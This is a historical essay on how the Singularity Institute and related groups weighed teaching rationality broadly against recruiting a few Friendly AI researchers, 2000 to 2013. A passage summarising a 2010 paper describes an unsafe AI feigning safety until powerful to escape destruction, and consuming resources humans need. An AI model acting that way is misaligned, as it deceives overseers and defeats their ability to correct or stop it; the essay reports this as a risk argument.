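# Raising the sanity waterline or recruiting exceptional talent: the choice in early AI risk outreach

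## Two aims and the organisations that pursued them

Between 2000 and 2013 a small group, most of them in or around a nonprofit called the Singularity Institute, tried to reduce the danger they expected from a future artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than any human. They pursued two aims. One was to make people in general reason better, which they called "raising the sanity waterline". The other was to find the very few people who could do the mathematical research they thought would make such an AI safe.

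Both aims drew on the same small budget and staff. Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed the Singularity Institute's staff in February 2011. They put its spending at around $500,000 a year, and his notes list four full-time employees (Karnofsky, 2011). At that scale, choosing between the aims meant deciding how individual people spent their time. The institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), for instance, has Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders, finishing his books on rationality before returning to mathematical research.

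### What the group feared and what it wanted to build

The worry goes back to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to improve their own design, and that each improvement would make them better at finding the next. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". In a short paper, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Anna Salamon, who was also on the institute's staff, and several others explained why the institute thought this prospect dangerous. They pointed out that human survival depends on scarce resources, and that a very capable AI might have other uses for them. If it could harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy, and its goals gave it a reason to, people could lose the means to live even if the AI bore them no ill will.

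They also thought that good behaviour in a weak system would be poor evidence of safety. An unsafe AI might imitate a safe one until it was powerful, because its makers would otherwise destroy it before it reached its goals. The change from weak to powerful could also come faster than anyone could prepare for it. If only the software was missing, there might already be enough computers to run many copies at high speed by the time somebody wrote the right program. The paper allows for diminishing returns as an AI uses up the easy improvements, and it gives no dates.

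The remedy was "Friendly" AI, which Yudkowsky had named in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). By 2010 the definition required an AI's motivations to be benevolent and to stay benevolent while the AI rewrote itself. The second requirement is hard to meet because a self-improving program might make a million successive changes to its own code, and none of them can have catastrophic effects. Yudkowsky and colleagues saw some hope because computer chips are almost perfectly predictable, so a mathematician might be able to prove what a program is trying to do even where nobody can prove that it will succeed. For example, inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue could not show that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but it might show that the program searched for winning positions rather than losing ones.

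Their other illustration was Gandhi. He would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he judges the pill by the values he has now. An AI that correctly predicts the effects of a change to itself should keep its goals for the same reason. The aim was therefore to pick out, from the enormous range of possible minds, one that would have good preferences from the start, rather than to add a conscience to a machine with bad ones.

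That leaves the question of which preferences are good. The authors thought human values were too complicated for anyone to write down by introspection. They also distrusted fixed lists, since an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They suggested that an AI might learn values by studying people, and might act on what people would ask for if they knew more and thought faster. These were research directions, and nobody had a design. The field that works on such problems is now called alignment research.

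Karnofsky (2012) accepted that AI carried enormous risks but doubted that trying to build a Friendly AI was the remedy. He imagined that a hundred of the most intelligent and best-qualified people in the world had checked the argument that a particular AI was Friendly. Even then, he put the chance of disaster above 90% if its builders switched it on, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. He thought it safer to build "tools", programs that work out the best action and display it, as Google Maps displays a route, but leave people to act. If he was right, even a successful search for Friendly AI researchers would have done little to make AI safer.

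### Why so few people were working on it

In its 2011 plan, the Singularity Institute called itself the only organisation dedicated to mitigating catastrophic risks from AI. The claim depends heavily on the word "dedicated", since the same plan names the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, as a possible partner for workshops on AI. A later outside judgement supports the general claim. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose executive director by then was Karnofsky, wrote in 2016 that the Singularity Institute had worked on the technical problem for many years while few others did, and had written about it in depth as early as 2001. Open Philanthropy also expressed strong reservations about the quality of the institute's research on the same page, which makes its acknowledgement more credible.

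In 2009 Yudkowsky argued that the field was so empty because most people did not reason well enough to see the case for it. In an essay that the website Read the Sequences reprints as *Rationality*, he wrote that many causes need supporters who are slightly more rational than usual, and that his own institute was an extreme example. (The reprint calls it the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a name it did not have until 2013.) After years of little progress, he had turned to producing rationalists first.

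The 2011 plan also hints at a different answer, that the work needed a kind of ability hardly anyone has. The Singularity Institute proposed to look for researchers at the Math Olympiad and Top Coder, a programming competition. It listed "precision" among its values, defined as the belief that only the exactly correct answer solves the most important problems.

Karnofsky's explanation was less flattering. He told the staff in 2011 that most of the people who ought to know best did not seem persuaded, since the famous ones ignored the institute's arguments and the ones he knew personally disagreed much as he did. According to Karnofsky's notes, the staff replied that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal, had found none, and was now a donor. His failure to find a rebuttal is weak evidence that none existed,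 but his support shows that the institute could win over able outsiders who looked for one.

### The broad strategy and the targeted strategy

The broad strategy is to improve the reasoning of many people and expect some of the benefit to reach AI risk. The targeted strategy is to identify and recruit the few people thought able to do Friendly AI research. The strategies differ in how outreach is meant to help, so a large audience does not always indicate the broad strategy. A popular book belongs to the targeted strategy if its backers care only about the few readers who become researchers. The Singularity Institute comes close to this in its plan, where it justifies Yudkowsky's books partly by the hope that their audiences "may contain the technical researchers we need".

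A theory of impact makes the difference visible. The term means the chain of steps by which people expect an activity to reduce AI risk. For the broad strategy the chain runs roughly as follows:

1. People learn general skills, such as weighing evidence and noticing their own biases.
2. They use those skills on unfamiliar questions, the risk from AI among them.
3. Some of them conclude that the risk is real.
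4. Some of those give money, volunteer, take up research, or make better decisions in a job that bears on AI.

Karnofsky reconstructed a chain of this sort in 2012, when he looked for a reason why an AI charity should spend its time on rationality training. In his reconstruction, more rational people would eventually give the mission more and better support. Yudkowsky and colleagues had sketched another version in 2010 that did not require anyone to join or fund anything. They argued that society as a whole decides how to handle a dangerous technology, so better forecasting and wider knowledge of the biases that distort thinking about catastrophes would raise the odds of a good outcome.

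The targeted approach involves fewer people but has a harder last step. Recruiters find people with strong evidence of talent and interest them in the problem. These recruits join a research team and solve the open questions of Friendly AI. Then whoever builds the first very powerful AI has to use the solution. In Karnofsky's summary of its view, the institute could build the AI itself or publish the theory to make other developers more likely to build a safe one. Building it was a distant prospect, and the staff told him in 2011 that such a project might cost several million dollars a year once they had the groundwork and the team.

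In practice one programme could serve both strategies by working as a funnel, a sequence of stages in which many people are reached, fewer stay involved and very few become researchers. The yield is a product:

researchers gained = people reached × share who stay × share of those who become researchers

In a hypothetical example, a blog that reaches 100,000 people, keeps one in a hundred as regular readers and turns one in 500 of those into a researcher gains two researchers. A summer school with 50 students gains the same number if it keeps in touch with all of them and one in 25 becomes a researcher. Which is better value for money depends on what each costs and on the shares of people it keeps and turns into researchers. The 2011 plan includes no estimate of either share. The comparison also depends on the value placed on the blog's other 99,998 readers, who are most of the point of the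 broad strategy but a by-product for a pure recruiter.

### Three meanings of "raising the waterline"

The phrase comes from Yudkowsky's essay *Raising the Sanity Waterline*, published on Read the Sequences in March 2009. The essay likens the general level of reasoning to a waterline that submerges common errors as it rises. People have since used the phrase for three ambitions that differ considerably in cost and in what would count as success.

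In the essay, the waterline is the level of sanity in society as a whole. Raising it means improving the thinking of millions of people, most of whom will never hear of the institute. The natural tools for this are schools, universities and widely read books, and success would have to show up in the general population.

"Raising the sanity waterline" can also mean improving reasoning within a self-selected community, the people who choose to read a blog about reasoning, go to its meetups or pay for a workshop. The Singularity Institute had such people in mind in 2011 when it wrote that it needed "a larger community of critical thinkers" for recruiting, carrying out projects and raising funds. Such a community can flourish without any change in how the public reasons. If its members do improve, it is also hard to show that the teaching was responsible, because they arrived with an unusual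 interest in thinking well.

The narrowest version of the aim is to improve the reasoning of people who will work on AI or otherwise affect how it turns out. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a workshop organisation that grew out of the institute, adopted this as its focus in 2016. This is very close to the targeted strategy, but adds training to recruitment. It would succeed if a small number of people did better research and made better decisions, whether or not the average reader became more skilled.

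The same weekend workshop can fit all three descriptions, so a donor, a teacher and a participant may each support it for a different reason. Salamon (2016), in *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*, admitted to a misunderstanding of roughly this kind. She thought she had "goofed this up" with two colleagues who had joined CFAR in 2012 to create a rationality organisation that favoured no particular cause. By her own account, written four years after they joined, such lapses came mostly from poor planning rather than deviousness.

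### The organisations and the people

Yudkowsky and two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. It held an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 and sold it to Singularity University, a separate organisation, in December 2012. The institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two organisations, and on 30 January 2013 it announced the new one, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI (2013). In a notice on its new website, which appeared soon afterwards, MIRI described a recent shift from "movement-building" to technical research.

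Less Wrong is a community blog on rationality. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Yudkowsky began writing in November 2006 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog he shared with Robin Hanson, and founded Less Wrong in early March 2009 with his earlier posts as its first content. Readers know those posts as the Sequences.

According to the 2011 plan, the institute wanted to move rationality training to another organisation so that it could concentrate on Friendly AI, and CFAR took over that job. Critch writes in *The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)* that he founded it between 2011 and 2012 with Salamon, Julia Galef and Michael Smith. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* dates the announcement of its name to May 2012. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality General Support* describes CFAR's workshops as teaching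 people to avoid known cognitive biases and form better mental habits. The two organisations were never fully separate. Salamon had worked for the institute before she helped to found CFAR, and Open Philanthropy notes that CFAR received substantial support from the institute at the start. SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically gifted high school students that began in 2012, also received substantial early support from the institute.

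Michael Vassar and Luke Muehlhauser ran the institute in the years when it had to choose between the two aims. Vassar was president from 2009 to 2012 and Muehlhauser was executive director from 2011 to 2015, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. So the change of name and the turn to research both happened during Muehlhauser's term.

Karnofsky, an outsider to the institute, wrote in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) that it was a shame many people laughed off discussion of AI risk, but advised that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. Two years later he complained of a "disconnect" between the institute's goals and its activities, because the core staff seemed busier with Less Wrong posts and rationality training than with AI or the theory of Friendliness. Muehlhauser read a draft and replied that he generally agreed with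 the complaints. Where he thought them mistaken, he conceded that the institute had never answered them clearly in writing.

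## The search for a few exceptional programmers, 2000 to 2008

The targeted strategy came first. Yudkowsky was looking for programmers years before he began the Sequences in November 2006, and the Singularity Institute still called the search a top priority in 2004. But the strategy grew out of an older plan, in which AI was meant to protect against other dangers.

### From an open-source industry to a private team

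In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed a way to reach the "singularity", by which he meant the creation of an intelligence greater than any human's. He proposed building a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person and set off the kind of intelligence explosion that Good had described. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He therefore wanted a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, so that it would arrive before a nanotechnological war.

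At this stage Yudkowsky did not believe that a small group could build an AI. He thought a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding, so he proposed making the core design open-source, like the Linux operating system, which would let anyone read, use and improve the code. Volunteers would do much of the testing and contribute ideas as well as labour. To attract more of them, early versions would help ordinary programmers write and debug software. Companies would pay for this help, and an industry would grow around the design. He had told a mailing list in June 1999 that he first had to make sure there was a programming community capable of coding the AI. The institute would begin with one or two full-time developers and later employ a couple of dozen people, only some of them researchers.

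This plan needed many people, but none of them had to reason better. Yudkowsky wanted rich supporters in Silicon Valley, programmers who believed in seed AI, chief executives willing to use it, and politicians who would leave it alone.

Yudkowsky dropped most of the plan soon after the institute opened in July 2000. That May, he had announced a new version of his design, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, writing, "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." In a note he later added to the plan, he attributed the change to this work. He now believed a seed AI might need fewer resources than he had thought, so a private research team could design it, and the institute no longer intended to develop it as open source. The industry became a fallback in case the problem proved harder than expected.

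A year later, somebody on a mailing list asked whether ten or twenty part-time programmers could do any harm by working under the institute's guidance. Yudkowsky answered that the institute might open-source the development of tools. In a second message that day, Yudkowsky (2001) explained why he would not go much further. A loosely attached volunteer could take on a component only if somebody could isolate it and define it clearly, and he expected most of the work to demand "continuous creativity and deep understanding from everyone on the team". Much of the case for the targeted strategy depends on that belief, because extra people of ordinary ability add little if most of the work cannot be split up.

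Yudkowsky later gave another reason for keeping the team small, even if talent were plentiful. *Transcription of Eliezer's January 2010 video Q&A* records his argument that if many people understood how to build an AI, one of them would use the knowledge to throw together a simpler, less careful one that destroyed the world. He concluded that the understanding had to stay within a group small enough to contain no defector. He pictured "nine people and a brain in a box in a basement", and thought everything else the movement did should contribute to that.

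### What the institute asked of applicants

The institute described the people it wanted on a wiki page called "So You Want to be a Seed AI Programmer". The original link later broke, and readers now know the page mainly through quotations. *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017), a blog post with some of the longest quotations, dates the page to 2003, when Yudkowsky was 24. Some Less Wrong readers have dated it about a year earlier. It existed by May 2004, when Tyler Emerson, the institute's new executive director, linked to it in the first issue of a bulletin, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), as the requirements for team members.

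Yudkowsky expected some tasks to be easy to separate from the deep problems of AI, and thought any good enough programmer could do them. Depending on how many such tasks there were, the team might have a few places for "nongeniuses", but he warned that competition for those places would be very tight. He asked for programming ability, experience and sustained, reliable output, and said some knowledge of cognitive science would help. The team would probably work in Java. Academic credentials counted for little. He wrote that he was tempted to call a doctorate in AI a disadvantage, but would not hold anyone's "reckless youth" against them.

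He said that he had written much of the wiki page "for the express purpose of scaring people away", and believed that the people he would eventually hire needed only a hint of what it contained. That assumes that good candidates know they are good. The institute's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, from December 2009, provides some evidence against this assumption. It reports that more than one "brilliant, capable person" had not made contact for fear of not being good enough, though it does not attribute this to the wiki page.

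The page also lost the institute some goodwill in 2017. According to *Yudkowsky and MIRI*, a machine learning researcher cited it that year as obviously the work of a crank, and thought the same of everything connected with Yudkowsky, including effective altruism. The blogger, who had at first taken the page for a parody, asked Yudkowsky whether he would retract it. Yudkowsky skimmed it and said he felt more like a scientist looking back at an old paper whose conclusions he would no longer put that way.

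### The chemist and the levels above him

By 2008 Yudkowsky had a theory of why most willing volunteers could not help, which he set out in a series of essays that September. In *The Level Above Mine* he placed himself a level below E. T. Jaynes, a physicist known for his work on probability. He applied the same idea of levels to would-be AI researchers in *Above-Average AI Scientists* (2008), which opens with a story about a volunteer.

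The man had a master's degree in chemistry and was eager to start work on Friendly AI. Yudkowsky thought him a nice person and had trouble explaining to him that he "didn't have a hope". The man replied that if somebody with a master's in chemistry was not intelligent enough, Yudkowsky would not have much luck finding anyone to help him, implying that a standard that excludes nearly everybody is probably wrong.

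Yudkowsky answered that people find it hard to distinguish between levels of ability above their own. To the chemist, the scale seemed to end not far above a master's degree, but it went much further. Yudkowsky applied the point to the very best people too. The best physicist in ancient Greece, for example, probably could not have imagined Newton.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that a master's degree is close to the top. But it does not settle how high the bar for the job should have been or whether the chemist met it, and Yudkowsky mentions no test or trial task that he gave the man. The chemist was also right that the institute would have little luck. Its poor results could be because hardly anyone could do the job, but a bar set higher than necessary would explain them equally well.

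Most of the essay concerns professionals in artificial general intelligence (AGI), the attempt to build a machine with the breadth of human intelligence. At an early AGI conference, Yudkowsky had lunch with a creationist who headed a funded project at a major corporation and had better credentials than Yudkowsky and probably at least three times his pay. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody had to pass a test before starting an AGI project. He judged the typical person at such conferences to be an above-average scientist, visibly better than the crowd at a mainstream AI conference he had attended, but well below leading figures such as John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, and Peter Norvig of Google.

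He put this down to self-selection. In the early days someone like McCarthy would take on the whole problem because nobody knew how hard it was. By 2008 people of Norvig's ability knew their limits and did well in mainstream AI, which left AGI largely to those who underestimated it. This is awkward for a recruiter, because it implies that most volunteers are unsuitable and that suitable people are busy with other work. It also helps explain the institute's later interest in mathematical competitions, where it could look for talent without waiting for volunteers.

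The theory also counts against the wiki page. If people are bad at judging levels of ability above their own, an unqualified applicant will not think a warning applies to him, however stern it is, but a gifted and modest one may well think it does. A page designed to scare people away would then select for confidence at least as much as for ability.

Yudkowsky's "levels" had no agreed scale. He wrote in the essay that an average engineer was at least six levels above natural selection, and explained in the comments that a year of an engineer's effort seemed to him worth about a million years of evolution, which makes each level a factor of ten. But he added that the levels separating him from Jaynes were of a different kind, for which he gave no measure. In practice he judged people by talking to them. A commenter signing as Ben G objected that Yudkowsky might be rating people on the type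 of thinking he valued most, when nobody yet knew which type AGI would need.

Yudkowsky replied that he was making only broad distinctions, not ranking twenty similar candidates for a job, and that nobody can fake mathematics in conversation. He accepted the force of Robin Hanson's point that any agreement between his impressions and people's reputations might only show that he and everyone else responded to the same cues. But he would not discard his own judgement until somebody offered a better standard. That seems reasonable for choosing colleagues, but if a search is run this way, nobody can find out how many good people it has turned away.

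### A few geniuses or many assistants

The chemist found a defender in the comments. James Miller argued that most of the benefits of innovation come from gradual improvements to existing products, and that for this purpose fifty people with barely enough ability for a chemistry master's were far more valuable than one person of Yudkowsky's intelligence. Carl Shulman suggested in reply that a fiftyfold difference in productivity between the weakest and strongest mathematicians or programmers should surprise nobody. He then separated two claims:

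- Four geniuses with 200 passable assistants will do better than six geniuses.
- 2,000 passable programmers will do better than four geniuses with 200 passable assistants.

Miller pointed out that passable programmers contribute something on either claim. So the chemist could help after all, if he learned enough programming.

Suppose that people's contributions add up, and that a passable programmer contributes a fraction *a* of what a genius does. Four geniuses with 200 assistants then outperform six geniuses alone only if 4 + 200*a* > 6, so *a* must be more than 1/100. The 2,000 programmers outperform the four geniuses with assistants if 2,000*a* > 4 + 200*a*, which requires only that *a* is more than 1/450. On this assumption, anyone who prefers the four geniuses with assistants to the six without must also prefer the 2,000 programmers to both.

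One commenter was confident that six geniuses would beat 2,000 passable programmers in most fields but lose to four geniuses with 200 helpers. Those two claims are consistent only if helpers multiply what the geniuses achieve and accomplish little without them. I find no reply from Yudkowsky to this comparison, but when a commenter accused him of deciding after a few minutes' chat that people could not contribute, he answered, "I didn't say 'can't contribute', I said they couldn't have cracked it." He was defending his verdict on the AGI researchers, which was much milder than his verdict on the chemist.

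If helpers multiply the work of geniuses, the chemist becomes useful only once the geniuses have arrived and have work to hand over. People on the institute's circle of mailing lists had already discussed in 2005 whether AI work divides in that way. Michael Wilson had tried to design an AGI with other people and found that this did not work for any serious design, because each person needed to understand the parts that the others were building. He expected the first AGI to come from "one mad genius" with a team of implementers. Justin Corwin (2005) knew of no evidence that single inventors produce complex finished designs. He wrote that Google looked like the simple idea of two students, but that other people had designed the file system and computing clusters that made it work. He also thought that anyone working alone was too likely to get stuck or make conceptual mistakes. Wilson was drawing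 on direct experience, but it came from early attempts in a field where nobody had yet succeeded.

### What the search produced

In May 2004 the development team had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky. Emerson appealed for people with expertise in software engineering and cognitive science, and said suitable volunteers might be able to start at once. But they could not have started building, because the theory of Friendliness was unfinished and the institute's policy was not to begin any project that might endanger humanity until it had proved that the net result would be good for everyone.

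There was also very little money. Yudkowsky appealed for new funding for his research fellowship in November 2002. In a 2004 bulletin, the institute sought donors to match up to $10,000 in gifts towards a "subsistence salary" for him. It listed two major contributions for March and April, of $7,000 and $1,200, and monthly pledges totalling $280. A first-rate programmer would have had to give up a good salary to join, so the unfilled positions are weak evidence that nobody had the ability to fill them. Other kinds of help were easier to find. In the same bulletin, the institute announced an executive director and an advocacy director, and thanked nine volunteers by name.

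The next dated record is a Q&A from January 2010, just after the period. Asked what would happen to the research if a meteorite hit him, Yudkowsky named Marcello Herreshoff as the main person he had worked with on Friendly AI. He said Herreshoff could not yet replace him and that he knew of nobody else who could, "or I'd be working with them". The two records each show at most one principal colleague, but they do not give a headcount for 2008, and others may have come and gone in between. When a reader asked about interesting progress by people outside the institute's supervision, Yudkowsky named only Wei Dai.

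Yudkowsky's work with Herreshoff also suggests that ability can't be ranked on a single scale, since the two had different strengths and the team needed both. In 2011 Yudkowsky recalled watching Herreshoff prove in 30 seconds a result that Yudkowsky had failed to prove in an hour. But when Yudkowsky looked at one of Herreshoff's results and felt that it was wrong, he was right perhaps half the time.

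Yudkowsky gave more than one account of what had gone wrong. In 2008 he wrote that when young he had compared himself with other people who meant to build AGI, and so became far too impressed with his own ability. In January 2010 he admitted that he had gone on urging people to "rush ahead and write code" even after he realised that Friendliness would be a problem, because he expected sneers if he stopped to work on theory. By then he thought the missing ingredient was mathematics that explained the structure of intelligence, and if he was right, the wiki page had advertised for the wrong skills.

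In 2011 Yudkowsky blamed the trouble on the audience, as he had in 2009 when he explained why he was producing rationalists first. He argued that people who did not know, for example, that their sympathy barely grows with the number of victims would always find some cause more appealing than AI research. That explanation does not fit the chemist's case well, because the chemist was already persuaded and Yudkowsky turned him down for lack of ability. Teaching people to reason might bring in more volunteers like the chemist. Yudkowsky still wanted geniuses in 2010, and he worried that if too many other people took up the problem they would "just generate noise".

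## The rationality essays and the founding of Less Wrong, 2006 to 2009

While the search for programmers was making no progress, Yudkowsky was attracting a much larger audience with his blogging. According to the *Overcoming Bias* page on his website, he posted on the blog of that name every day from August 2007 to May 2009 because he suspected that a daily deadline would make him write faster. The posts drew about a quarter of a million page views a month, or about 25,000 readers if a typical reader opened ten pages a month.

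The essays took Yudkowsky, whom the institute relied on for its research, about 21 months of daily writing. In March 2009, a supporter signing as RickJS admitted in a comment on *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes* that he had sometimes worried about this. He had wanted Yudkowsky to work out the theory of Friendly AI, but had held back from saying so. He was reassured by the essay, one of two that Yudkowsky posted that month on his new site, Less Wrong, about what a supply of better reasoners would be good for.

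### Religion as a symptom

The first of the two, *Raising the Sanity Waterline*, appeared on 12 March 2009. Yudkowsky asked his readers to imagine that religion vanished overnight. He thought people would be better off, but whatever had allowed them to believe in it would still be there. He compared religion to a dead canary in a coal mine, because removing the bird would not remove the gas that killed it.

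Yudkowsky then proposed a thought experiment. A teacher gives a course in general reasoning but may not mention or hint at religion. Five years later, somebody surveys the students and a control group to count how many in each have lost their religion. Yudkowsky asked what the teacher should have taught. His answer was mostly a list of subjects he had already written about, including the rules of evidence, Occam's razor (the preference for simpler explanations), the pressure to conform, and how to recognise an explanation that explains nothing. The teacher could illustrate the last with good non-religious examples, such as vitalism, the discarded theory that living things run on a special life force.

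Yudkowsky thought that a scientist who was still religious could not be applying an explicit understanding of what evidence is and why it works. The material was elementary, and nearly all of it would fit into a single undergraduate course with no prerequisites. He named two Nobel laureates who had evidently never taken such a course, the chemist Richard Smalley and the game theorist Robert Aumann. Their colleagues could not have taken it either, he argued, because they would have corrected the two men or pitied them too much to give them a prize. He suggested that nobody could win a Nobel while arguing for the existence of Santa Claus. He concluded that the waterline was very low even among top scientists, and that most of the work would remain even if Richard Dawkins and the other prominent atheists of the day won completely.

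The essay does not discuss AI, and the laureates are an awkward example for anyone who wants to connect it to AI. They suggest that talented people with scientific training can still reason badly about some things, which is a reason to teach reasoning even to the gifted. But Smalley and Aumann did first-rate research without the course. If Friendly AI research is like chemistry or game theory in this respect, the course would help the people deciding whether to support the research more than the people doing it.

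Yudkowsky also assumed that a person with a false belief lacks the skill that would have prevented it. A commenter who ran a self-help training group disagreed, because in his experience people did not recognize their own beliefs as beliefs and so never thought to apply the skill to them. He told his students that all negative motivation was bad for long-term goals, but they still made exceptions for fears they saw as plain facts, such as the need to pay the bills. He expected that a course that didn't mention religion would not change most students' religious beliefs.

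Yudkowsky replied that the remedy was deeper understanding. He argued that somebody who has only memorised the figure for gravity will use it in a physics test, but somebody who understands the calculus behind it can apply that calculus to many other problems. Similarly, a person who knows "on a gut level" that nobody can draw an accurate map of a city without looking at it should need little extra incentive to apply this to his own beliefs. The critic answered that even then a person could not search his whole memory and replace everything that conflicted with the new principle. Another commenter suggested copying cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients practise on their own beliefs as homework.

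Nobody in the discussion had more than anecdotes about whether the teaching worked. One reader predicted that students would repeat the material in an exam, but that to change their everyday thinking "you probably need to have taught them songs about it in kindergarten". Another replied that Overcoming Bias had changed how he and several acquaintances thought, though they had all found it later in life than that. A third objected that only people who already wanted to be rational would read such a blog. At least one reader had come because he liked Hanson as an economist, but the objection was still a good reason not to generalise from the readership to the public. Somebody then proposed doing basic research on whether a survey could detect "this 'rationality' thing" at all, before teaching the material in a college seminar and following up with the students a year later.

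### One supply of rationalists for many causes

In the second essay, posted on 29 March, Yudkowsky said that he had turned to creating rationalists "after years of bogging down" over his own cause. He thought other causes had a milder version of the same problem. Atheists and campaigners for legal marijuana have little in common, but both need listeners who can face an uncomfortable fact even when it undermines a good tirade. Both groups therefore benefit if each teaches a little of that general principle.

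Such teaching has what economists would call spillovers, or benefits to people who did not pay for it. Yudkowsky accepted this cheerfully, along with the fact that not all of his rationalists would care about his project. His original wording, which a commenter quotes, was "You can't capture all the value you create, and you shouldn't try." The later book edition, on Read the Sequences, has only the milder claim that trying "can have poor side effects".

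Yudkowsky had a psychological reason for wanting causes to stop competing. The incoming president of an organisation he did not name had noticed that it got nowhere by telling people "This is the best thing you can do", while the X Prize Foundation, which offers large prizes for technical feats, did very well with rich people by telling them "Here is a cool thing you can do". (Vassar took over the Singularity Institute that year, so the organisation may well have been Yudkowsky's own.) A claim to be the best needs more proof, and it invites comparisons that make giving less satisfying. Yudkowsky also doubted that donors divide up a fixed sum. They keep separate mental accounts and like to spread their gifts in case one cause fails, so hearing about another cause may lead them to give more in total.

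To illustrate the incentives with invented numbers, suppose ten causes each have $1,000 to spend. A cause that spends its money arguing its own case gains three supporters. If it instead spends the money teaching people to reason, it produces 20 rationalists, and two of them go to each cause.

- If every cause argues its own case, each gains 3 supporters.
- If every cause teaches, each gains 20.
- If nine teach and one argues its own case, that one gains 18 from the others' teaching and 3 from its own efforts, or 21.

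So all ten do far better if they all teach, but each does slightly better by free riding, leaving the teaching to the rest. In general, let *r* be the number of rationalists that $1,000 of teaching produces, *s* the share of them who come to support a particular cause, and *d* the number of supporters that $1,000 of direct argument would win. A cause acting alone should teach only if *rs* > *d*. If *n* causes have equal shares and *nrs* > *d*, each is better off when all of them teach than when all argue their own case.

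The formula also shows why Yudkowsky might have gone ahead without any allies. Years of little progress mean that *d* was very low for AI. If *d* is below *rs* (two supporters in the example), teaching is worth the money even if every other cause benefits without contributing. But that depends on *s*, the share of new rationalists who would take an interest in AI, which he did not estimate.

One commenter gave a real example of the problem. Many charities would benefit if people cared more about the difference between saving ten lives and saving ten thousand, but any charity that promoted this concern would seem cold for discussing lives in terms of cost-effectiveness. Its reputation alone would suffer, while every charity would share the benefit. A later commenter thought the effective altruism movement was putting the essay's ideas into practice, although effective altruists compare causes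 openly and Yudkowsky had wanted to confine such comparisons to specialised forums.

Yudkowsky recognised that the arrangement could have "a commons problem" but did not think it would be hard to solve. If a group refused to share its rationalists, or to tell them that other worthwhile projects existed, the shared websites and teaching materials could stop mentioning that group.

Two commenters raised further difficulties in April 2013, when MinibearRex (2013) reposted a summary of the essay for discussion. TitaniumDragon thought that an agreement not to argue about priorities would help whichever project broke it, and that people with bad projects would be especially likely to propose one. Specialised forums partly address this, but only for supporters who visit them. Viliam_Bur pointed out that some movements would lose from more rationality, and wondered whether they had already formed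 a silent coalition against it.

### The public or a larger pool of supporters

Parts of the second essay do favour a broad public effort. Yudkowsky wanted bystanders as well as supporters to see the case for a cause, and a cause such as legalising marijuana has to persuade many bystanders. If the benefits of better reasoning are as widely spread as he believed, that is also the standard argument for providing it to everyone.

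His practical proposals suggest a much smaller aim. The shared teaching material was for causes to show to "their supporters", people already active in something. Free riders could be penalised only within an organised community, because no website can stop a cause from benefiting if schools teach the whole population to reason. At the end, he looked forward to a better chance of "finding ten of us in any given city". Ten people are 0.001% of a city of a million, which is enough for a good meetup but too few to have a detectable effect on the city's average rationality.

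The alliance also had limits. In the original essay, Yudkowsky wrote that somebody with a project to find homes for stray puppies was probably exploiting "bugs in human psychology" and should not count as part of the common project of human progress. Several readers objected, and one argued that moral progress consists of widening the circle of beings people care about. The book edition replaces the puppy example with salsa dancing.

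The argument is therefore a better case for enlarging the pool of supporters than for a campaign to educate the public. It still calls for more than recruiting a research team, since Yudkowsky was content for most people in the pool to work on something else.

Hanson had his own argument for putting rationality first. According to Econlib's summary of one of his talks, people who disagree with you about your cause are usually more right than you think, so you should work on overcoming bias before committing to any cause. Yudkowsky expected better reasoning to bring people to his cause, but Hanson's argument implies that it might equally lead some of them away. If so, *s* can't be known until the rationalists have been trained and asked. In 2011 Karnofsky reported that the people he knew personally mostly disagreed with the institute, which suggests that *s* was not close to 1.

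### What Yudkowsky said the essays were for

Yudkowsky gave a different kind of explanation in *Go Forth and Create the Art!* on 23 April 2009. He wrote that he had developed his techniques "in the course of my own projects", which was why so much of the material concerned cognitive reductionism, or explaining thought in terms of simpler processes that are not themselves thoughts. He warned readers that the material might not work as well for them. According to a summary that Less Wrong's readers later recirculated, he had mainly developed the art of reaching true beliefs. He left much to others, including fighting procrastination, coordinating groups, writing better introductory material, and finding ways to teach people and check that they had learned.

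This describes where the material came from, while the March essay describes what he hoped it would achieve. Together they suggest that he offered a wide audience ideas he had worked out for a narrow problem. A course designed for the public from the start would probably have had less about reductionism and more about procrastination. Both statements date from the founding of Less Wrong, when he had already been writing the essays for over two years, so they are partly recollections of why he began.

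After Less Wrong was running, Yudkowsky told the mathematician John Baez in an interview that one of his great motives had been to "immunize people against all the usual mistakes" in thinking about Friendly AI. In his view, the subject combines the pitfalls of thinking about AI, morality and very powerful agents, and a single error is enough to ruin a chain of reasoning. He said this took two years of writing on his part and at least a month of reading for each person.

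That is a narrower purpose than the one he gave in March 2009, because thinking clearly about marijuana doesn't require a month's preparation on Friendly AI. But it fits the April statement well, since techniques that came out of his AI work are the ones most likely to prevent mistakes about AI. In the same interview he described the task as getting "the really smart competent people" either to join a cautious AI project or to stay out of the field. He also hoped people would scorn anyone who claimed to have a design for a self-improving AI but could not explain how its goals would stay stable. He needed an informed audience much larger than the research team for that.

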